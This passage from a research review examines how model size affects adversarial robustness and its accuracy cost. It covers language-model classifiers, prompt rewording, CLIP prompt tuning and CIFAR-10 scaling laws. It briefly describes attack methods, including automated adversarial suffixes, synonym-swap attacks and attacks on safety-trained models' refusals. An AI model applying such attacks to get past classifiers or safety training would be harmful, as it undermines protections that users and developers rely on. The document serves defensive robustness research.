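Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied attacks on Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion. They tuned the models' weights to turn them into classifiers for six tasks, including detecting spam and judging whether film reviews were positive. In most of the attacks, an automated search chose a short string to add to the end of the text so that the model would err. They measured robustness by the attack success rate, the share of originally correct answers that the attack turned into wrong ones.

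Size alone did not guarantee robustness. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were just as mixed. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks better on a seventh task, which required them to refuse harmful requests, but those versions had already had safety training.

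Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked text. Each round had three steps:

1. They attacked some training texts, using the current version of the model.
2. They added 200 of the new attacked texts to a growing pool.
3. They trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data.

On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation in total because each round used more.

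This seems to support the idea that a larger CLIP encoder needs fewer images to learn a robust prompt, although part of the larger models' advantage came from starting out more robust. Howe and colleagues found that models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so larger models that began more robust kept their lead but didn't widen it. Size helped more clearly when the attacker moved the added string to shortly before the end of the text. Larger models then kept most of their protection, while many smaller ones kept less. No size was reliably protected when the string came at the start.

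Attackers also got more from extra computation than defenders did. When a defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep the success rate at 2% by less than doubling their own. This was true at every model size tested, although the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. The comparison is of growth rates rather than total computation, since a developer trains a model once and an attacker has to spend computation on each text.

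### Was there any clean accuracy to lose?

Howe and colleagues tracked clean accuracy during adversarial training, and it usually stayed level or improved. If small models lose no clean accuracy when they are made robust, that loss can't shrink in larger models.

This evidence is limited in two ways. Each clean test used only 500 texts, which gives a standard error of about 1 point for a model that is 95% accurate, so a small loss could go unnoticed. The baseline was also the same model before adversarial training, and it then received further training that included clean text. A fairer baseline would be a model given the same amount of extra training on clean text alone, which might have improved more.

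The type of attack may also explain the result. An added string leaves the original text intact, so a model can learn to ignore the string without losing useful evidence. Attacks that replace words are more like attacks on images, since they change the evidence.

### Attacks that replace words

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) used two attacks of this kind, TextFooler and A2T, which swap words for near-synonyms. They tuned the weights of several models to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias. In the adversarial version of this tuning, attacked texts made up 10% of the training data.

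The next table averages their results over the three datasets, with each model tested right after training on that dataset. Each cell lists the smaller model's result first. The changes in points are relative to training without attacked text.

| Models | Clean accuracy, TextFooler version | Accuracy under TextFooler | Clean accuracy, A2T version | Accuracy under A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 and 340 million parameters | −1.6, −0.3 | +1.8, +5.8 | −1.6, −2.1 | −1.1, −1.5 |
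| RoBERTa, 125 and 355 million | −0.3, −0.7 | +6.2, +5.7 | −2.1, −2.2 | −1.5, −1.6 |
| GPT-2, 117 and 345 million | +0.6, −2.1 | +1.2, +2.5 | −0.8, −2.9 | −1.1, −0.4 |

The larger model did worse on clean accuracy in five of the six comparisons. Only BERT in the TextFooler version fits the scaling claim, with the larger model losing less clean accuracy and gaining more robustness. In the A2T version, all six models lost clean accuracy and were less accurate under attack. When Turbal and colleagues retested the models on all three datasets at the end, adversarial training had improved clean accuracy for most of the BERT and RoBERTa models, perhaps because it reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks. But the larger model again did worse in five of the six comparisons.

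I wouldn't treat this as good evidence against the scaling claim either, because some of the figures look wrong. After adversarial training with TextFooler, the larger BERT is exactly 2.05 points more accurate than the smaller one in all six reported results. Without adversarial training, the medium GPT-2 is exactly 3.96 points more accurate than the small one on all three datasets. Accuracies measured separately would hardly ever differ by the same amount each time. Turbal and colleagues also tested a GPT-2 with 762 million parameters, which the table leaves out because its TextFooler results are identical with and without adversarial training.

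Their main experiment tested whether tuning a model on one dataset before another makes it easier to attack. It often did, though the effect was generally smaller in larger models. The models were tuned in the ordinary way, so this result doesn't show how much clean accuracy is lost when models are tuned for robustness.

Changing how a model is tuned can improve robustness more than adversarial training does. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) trains all the weights but has the model answer by predicting a word in a template, instead of adding a new classification layer. With GPT-2 on a set of yes-or-no questions, this change raised robust accuracy from 20.2% to 28.7%, and adversarial training then added only 1.4 points. Clean accuracy held steady or improved. These experiments don't compare model sizes, but they resemble the CLIP results in which a better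 method reduced the accuracy loss without a larger encoder.

### Reworded instructions

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), compared ten ways of training models to answer consistently when an instruction is reworded. The models were Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion. Sadrieh trained them on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, with several human-written versions of the instructions for each. The main measure was how much the score for a single question varied between wordings.

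By that measure, size mattered more than method. Every 8-billion-parameter model had a lower variance than every small model, whichever training method it used. But the advantage is much less clear on other measures, as these averages over the ten methods show:

| Measure | Llama, 1B → 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B → 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across wordings, written answers | 0.111 → 0.032 | 0.115 → 0.033 |
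| Variance across wordings, choosing from listed answers | 0.163 → 0.148 | 0.064 → 0.058 |
| Gap between best and worst wording, written answers | 29 → 22 points | 22 → 30 points |

The larger models had about 70% less variance when they wrote their own answers, but only about 10% less when they ranked the possible answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from producing answers in a consistent form rather than from making steadier judgements. The gap between the best and worst wording even widened in Qwen3. Sadrieh also cites earlier work on Llama 2 chat models, in which variation between prompts rose slightly from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion.

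The models differed in training method as well as size. Sadrieh trained all the weights of the small models but used LoRA for the large ones. Sadrieh also left the output layer of Qwen3-8B untrained, which may explain some of that model's odd results.

The same problem affects the one comparison that resembles a trade of accuracy for robustness. Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's methods, resolves conflicts between the weight changes from different prompt wordings. Compared with training on the same mix of wordings without it, Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance of the small models' written answers and lowered their average scores by 0.4 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen3. On the larger Llama, it cut the variance by about a quarter with no loss of accuracy. On the larger Qwen3, it lowered the score by 1.1 points without reducing the variance. Sadrieh suspects that Prompt-TIES works poorly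 with LoRA, so the weaker gains in robustness may be unrelated to model size.

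## How far can the trend be expected to continue?

Nobody can say with much precision how far the trend will continue, because only two encoder sizes have comparable figures for the accuracy that robust prompts lose on new classes. Those two figures are consistent with almost any forecast for a model with billions of parameters. The scaling laws that other researchers have fitted to robustness mostly predict slow gains, but none predicts how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange. The loss will probably keep shrinking in percentage points where accuracy is close to its ceiling, but it shows no dependable trend in log-odds.

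### Two sizes fit almost any curve

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, APT lost 12.6 points of clean accuracy on new classes with ViT-B/32, whose image encoder has about 88 million parameters, and 9.4 points with ViT-L/14, whose image encoder has about 304 million. EVA-CLIP-18B's image encoder has 17.5 billion. How much clean accuracy would APT lose with an encoder of that size?

One possible curve is a power law, loss = a · N^(−b), where N is the number of parameters. The two measurements give

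b = ln(12.6/9.4) / ln(304/88) ≈ 0.24

The largest encoder has 17.5 billion parameters, 57.6 times as many as ViT-L/14's, so the power law gives a forecast loss of 9.4 × 57.6^(−0.24), or about 3.6 points. Another possible curve is a straight line in the logarithm of N, on which the loss falls by 5.9 points for every tenfold increase in size. The largest encoder is 1.76 tenfold increases beyond ViT-L/14's, so the forecast loss on this line is 9.4 − 10.4 = −1.0 points, which would mean that robust tuning improves clean accuracy on classes not used in tuning.

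The answer also depends on how one treats the averaging error in the published ViT-B/32 results, which may affect the ViT-L/14 results too:

| Averages used | Loss, ViT-B/32 | Loss, ViT-L/14 | Power law at 17.5 billion | Straight line at 17.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 11.4 points | 9.4 points | 5.0 points | 2.7 points |
| ViT-B/32 corrected | 12.6 points | 9.4 points | 3.6 points | −1.0 points |
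| Both corrected | 12.6 points | 10.4 points | 5.4 points | 3.0 points |

A curve that levels off fits just as well. For example, if the accuracy loss can never fall below 8 points, a power law for the amount above 8 passes exactly through 12.6 and 9.4 and predicts a loss of 8.0 points at 17.5 billion parameters.

Even if the straight line were the right form, extrapolation would magnify small measurement errors. With a standard error of 1 point in each loss, the forecast at 17.5 billion parameters would have a standard error of 5.4 points. FAP's loss in the same experiments rose with size, from 1.9 points to 3.3. Extrapolating it to 17.5 billion gives 7.8 points with a straight line and about 20 with a power law. These calculations only illustrate how little can be inferred from two model sizes, especially since the patch size changed along with the number of parameters.

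### Scaling laws for CIFAR-10

Forecasts have a firmer basis when researchers train many models under the same conditions. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, did this for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional network, with 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and the networks saw almost all of them only once. The law they fitted is

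L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

where L is the loss on attacked test images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. For perfect synthetic images, A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts this loss, L, into robust accuracy: 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L. An infinitely large model trained on unlimited perfect data would have a loss of 0.48 and a robust accuracy of about 90%. With training images from one of their best generators, the lowest possible loss, E, is about 0.56, which limits robust accuracy to about 84%.

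Model size has a fairly small effect in this law. With the same data, increasing the model from 88 million parameters to 304 million adds 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Increasing it further to 17.5 billion, far outside the fitted range, adds another 2.9 points.

The law can also be used to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Adversarial training in these experiments took about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations. As computation increases, the N and D that minimise L grow at nearly the same rate. By this standard, the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters and the same training computation reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a percentage point above the previous record.

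With a larger budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million images. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images, up from 93.11% for the 79-million-parameter network. Robustness and clean accuracy improved together, but the larger network's clean accuracy was still about 6 points below that of ordinary networks, which get close to 100% on CIFAR-10.

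To test the law's predicted ceiling, three team members classified the 2,629 attacked images that this network got wrong. On average, they chose the original label for about 64% of them. If people would get all the other images right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to that ceiling. The team judged 727 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class or seemed to show a different one. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5%.

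Three people from one research group are a small sample, so the match with the law could be partly luck. The ceiling also depends on the task. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and the budget was 8/255, whereas the CLIP experiments mostly use images 224 pixels wide and budgets of 1/255 to 4/255. People would probably find fewer of those attacked images ambiguous, so the ceiling for CLIP could be higher.

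### Why more computation is not enough

Reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, according to Bartoldson and colleagues, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. An earlier study was even less encouraging. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets with different sizes, losses, attack steps and training lengths. They took the best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computation and found that it grew as

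accuracy ∝ (operations)^0.01

Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%.

That law describes one set of training methods and doesn't hold when the methods change. The best of these 320 models reached 60.1%. At the fitted rate, reaching 73.7% would take about 700 million times as much computation, or several hundred thousand times as much with the highest exponent that rounds to 0.01. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% with far less, largely because they had hundreds of millions of synthetic images instead of one million. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noticed that accuracy improved faster with computation when they added synthetic images. Model size also mattered more in those runs.

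Unexplained differences in set-up can also affect robustness more than model size does. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier model with a reported robust accuracy of 63.6% but got 59.9%. According to their scaling law, making up that difference would take nearly 400 times as much computation.

More recent results on CIFAR-10 are better but fit the same picture of slow progress. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Their experiments also separate model size from training length:

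| Model | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Both models use the same patch size. When trained for the same number of passes, the larger model scored 0.4 points higher on clean accuracy and 0.9 points higher on robust accuracy than the smaller one. Training the smaller model for three times as many passes raised both accuracies by more than that. It also took slightly less computing time than training the larger model, because each training step took about 3.3 times as long on the larger model.

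None of these studies shows whether the drop in clean accuracy shrinks as models grow. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their scaling law to the TRADES loss, which combines errors on clean and attacked images, so the law does not separate the two. Debenedetti and colleagues fitted only robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues report clean accuracy at two sizes, but they do not compare it with that of the same models trained on clean images, so part of the larger model's gain may be due to size alone.

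### A steeper law for weaker attacks

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more optimistic law, based on a comparison of 36 published vision models, including several versions of CLIP. The attack success rate fell by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models are usually trained on more data, but when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, size still accounted for 12.5 points and data for only 0.5.

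The attacks were very different from those in prompt tuning. They included random colour changes, semi-transparent geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same classes. None used gradients or was designed to fool a particular model, so the results are closer to accuracy under distribution shift than to accuracy under PGD. An ordinary CLIP model of any size can do well on such images and still misclassify almost every image under AutoAttack.

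This law can't continue for long either. The fitted line for model size reaches an attack success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters and becomes negative beyond that. Individual models can also be far from the line. DINOv2-G, an image model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on carefully selected images, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, about half of what the line predicts. Most CLIP models were less robust than expected from the amount of their training data, and Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality of web images is the reason.

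### A 2026 law for language models

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) comes closer to measuring the sacrifice robustness requires, though in computation instead of accuracy. Canale reanalysed public results for Pythia language models, apparently those of Howe and colleagues, to estimate how much adversarial training each size needed to bring the attack success rate below 10%. The computation needed grew with model size N as N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much, which is a smaller share of its pretraining computation.

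Canale also defines a "capability cost", the capability a model loses when developers bring it to a fixed level of safety. This is almost the same as the clean accuracy lost at equal robust accuracy, but the N^0.60 law does not measure it.

Canale shows mathematically that if a cost is the sum of several power laws with different exponents, its slope on logarithmic scales can only rise as N grows, because the part with the largest exponent makes up more and more of the total. In that case, a fit to small models will underestimate the cost for large ones.

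APT's losses show how this could happen. The curve

loss = 9.05 · (N/88 million)^(−0.5) + 3.54 · (N/88 million)^0.2

passes through 12.6 points at 88 million parameters and 9.4 at 304 million. It bottoms out at 8.4 points near 1.2 billion parameters and climbs back to 10.9 at 17.5 billion. There is no evidence that APT's loss has these two parts, but it could combine overfitting that eases with size and undertraining that gets worse. In Canale's own experiments on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to train away false answers and risky stated preferences did rise more steeply at the larger sizes.

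### When the loss would fall, level off or rise

Rising accuracy is the most dependable reason to expect the loss in percentage points to shrink. On ViT-L/14, APT lowers clean accuracy on new classes from 54.1% to 44.7%, a loss of 9.4 points, or 0.38 in log-odds. For a better encoder, the same loss in log-odds would be 6.7 points starting from 80% accuracy and 3.9 points starting from 90%.

The accuracy lost to robustness would stop shrinking if researchers moved to harder datasets once the current ones became too easy. Where accuracy is below 50%, a stronger encoder can even lose more percentage points for the same loss in log-odds. Satellite photographs have been difficult for robust encoders of every size, so a set of tests with more such images would probably show a weaker trend.

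A larger perturbation budget would increase the loss of clean accuracy. All the comparisons between sizes keep the budget fixed, but a developer with a more robust model may want it to withstand stronger attacks. With hand-crafted prompts, the robust ViT-L/14 does about as well at 4/255 as the robust ViT-B/32 does at 1/255. Developers could therefore use the larger encoder's advantage to resist larger perturbations and save little or no clean accuracy. At very large budgets, robustness stops making sense as a goal because the perturbed images no longer show their original classes.

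Stronger attacks have a less direct effect. A new attack doesn't change the clean accuracy of an existing prompt, but it can show that the prompt is less robust than its developers thought. To reach the robustness they intended, they have to train against the stronger attack, which usually lowers clean accuracy. This happened with prompts for image-only transformers, where the drop in accuracy, measured in log-odds, grew with model size. In language models, attackers have also gained more than defenders from extra computation.

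The computation needed to train the encoder may also limit the trend. With ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, one step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. If total computation stays fixed while the model grows, the model is trained on fewer attacked images, and beyond some size the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts worse results. ViT-g/14, which was trained only briefly, may be an example.

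*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests the huge and giant encoders from AdvXL, the web-scale training method, inside models that take both images and text. On one test, the huge encoder scored 65.8 on clean images and the giant one 67.5, but both scored about 51 under a 4/255 attack. An AdvXL version of CLIP's Large encoder, which is smaller than both, scored 72.4 on clean images and 57.8 under attack. At this scale, the kind of training seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

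Better data could reduce the accuracy loss even if the model stayed the same size. Prach and Lampert found that networks designed for robustness were large enough to fit their training images robustly but still did badly on new images. More training data reliably made them more robust on three small image datasets. For CLIP, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on attacked web images with their own captions gave more robustness than earlier methods. Using the same kind of loss function on ImageNet images did not help, which suggests that the gain came from the web data. If larger models continue to come with broader adversarial training, the accuracy loss may well keep falling, but only partly because the models are larger.

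### What to expect for each kind of loss

The estimates below are judgements, and they assume a robust encoder, a budget of 4/255 and sizes from ViT-L/14 to about a billion parameters.

For classes used in tuning, the loss against a clean-tuned prompt will probably be 2 to 4 points. On ViT-B/32, Li and colleagues measured a drop from about 55% to 51%, or 0.15 in log-odds. APT scores 76% on base classes with ViT-L/14, where the same drop in log-odds would be about 2.7 points. The loss is about as likely as not to shrink in log-odds too. It shrank clearly between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 when researchers tuned the encoder's weights, but robust prompts fell slightly further behind text-only prompts on ImageNet between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

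APT is less accurate on new classes than a hand-crafted prompt, and there is perhaps a two in three chance that this gap will keep shrinking as models grow. At a billion parameters, it could plausibly be 3 to 9 points. It is unlikely to disappear, because nothing in APT's objective keeps the prompt useful for other classes. Methods whose objectives do this, like ADAPT, already lose less than 4 points at both model sizes. Their accuracy will probably stay within about 4 points of the hand-crafted prompt's, above or below, and depend more on how the encoder was trained than on its size.

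APT loses hardly any accuracy under distribution shift, so a larger encoder could recover little. On ViT-B/32, APT stayed within 2 points of the hand-crafted prompt, both on altered versions of ImageNet and on other datasets. It would be surprising if this gap changed by more than 2 points with encoder size, although nobody has run these tests on a larger encoder. The encoder's own adversarial training causes a separate loss of accuracy. On other datasets, that loss grew from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14, so broader training data are more likely to reduce it than more parameters.

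The gap between clean and robust accuracy is the measure most likely to keep narrowing, with perhaps a four-in-five chance. It halved between the two robust CLIP encoders even with a hand-crafted prompt. But the narrowing should slow. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' 79-million-parameter network had a gap of 21.5 points, and their 366-million-parameter network had a gap of 20.0. If their ceiling on robust accuracy is right, the gap can't fall below about 10 points without a loss of clean accuracy.

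### A study that could settle the question

Researchers still rarely test a series of models that differ only in size, so this evidence is missing. For example, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* uses ViT-B/32 for its main experiments and adds only a preliminary test on ViT-B/16. A decisive study needs at least five sizes. A power law that levels off has three unknowns, so it will always fit three sizes perfectly, and a fourth provides only one check.

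The study could work as follows:

1. Pretrain five CLIP models with image encoders of about 22 million, 70 million, 220 million, 700 million and 2.2 billion parameters. Give them the same patch size, image resolution, text encoder and training data, and train them long enough for the largest to benefit.
2. Adversarially fine-tune each image encoder three times, with different random seeds but the same data and budget.
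3. For each resulting encoder, tune one prompt on clean images and four on attacked images, with a different training budget for each of the four. Repeat this with five random selections of 16 images per class, always using the same selection for the clean and robust prompts.
4. Test every prompt on base and new classes with an AutoAttack that uses the learned prompt.
5. Compare the losses at a robust accuracy that all five sizes can reach, and report them in points and in log-odds for each dataset.
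6. Fit the candidate curves to the four smaller sizes and publish their predictions before testing the largest.

The separate rounds of encoder fine-tuning are essential. With ViT-B/32, FAP's change in accuracy on new classes varied by almost 8 points between encoders and attack budgets, and repeating the prompt tuning on a single encoder would miss whatever part of that variation came from the encoder. The settings also need to be tuned separately for each model size. When Wu and colleagues changed only the weight that TRADES gives to robustness, clean accuracy moved by 2.1 points while AutoAttack accuracy stayed within 0.6 points. The 2.1-point change is five times the clean accuracy they gained from the larger model at equal training length, so one poorly chosen setting could create or hide a trend.

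Fitting a straight line to results from five sizes spread over this range would reduce the standard error of the predicted loss at 17.5 billion parameters from 5.4 points to 1.3, if each measured loss again had a standard error of 1 point. The prediction would still assume that the loss follows a straight line, which is why the test on the largest model matters.

With ten datasets, the plan requires tuning 3,750 prompts. Chen and colleagues needed just under an hour to tune an APT prompt for ViT-L/14 on the texture dataset. If that were the average, the prompts would take about 3,600 GPU-hours, roughly a third of what Debenedetti and colleagues used for their 320 models. Pretraining and fine-tuning the encoders would take much more compute. A less compute-intensive version could use OpenCLIP's matched ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 and add two smaller models trained on the same data, but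 the text encoder would then vary with model size, and the forecast would have to extrapolate further beyond the largest model tested.
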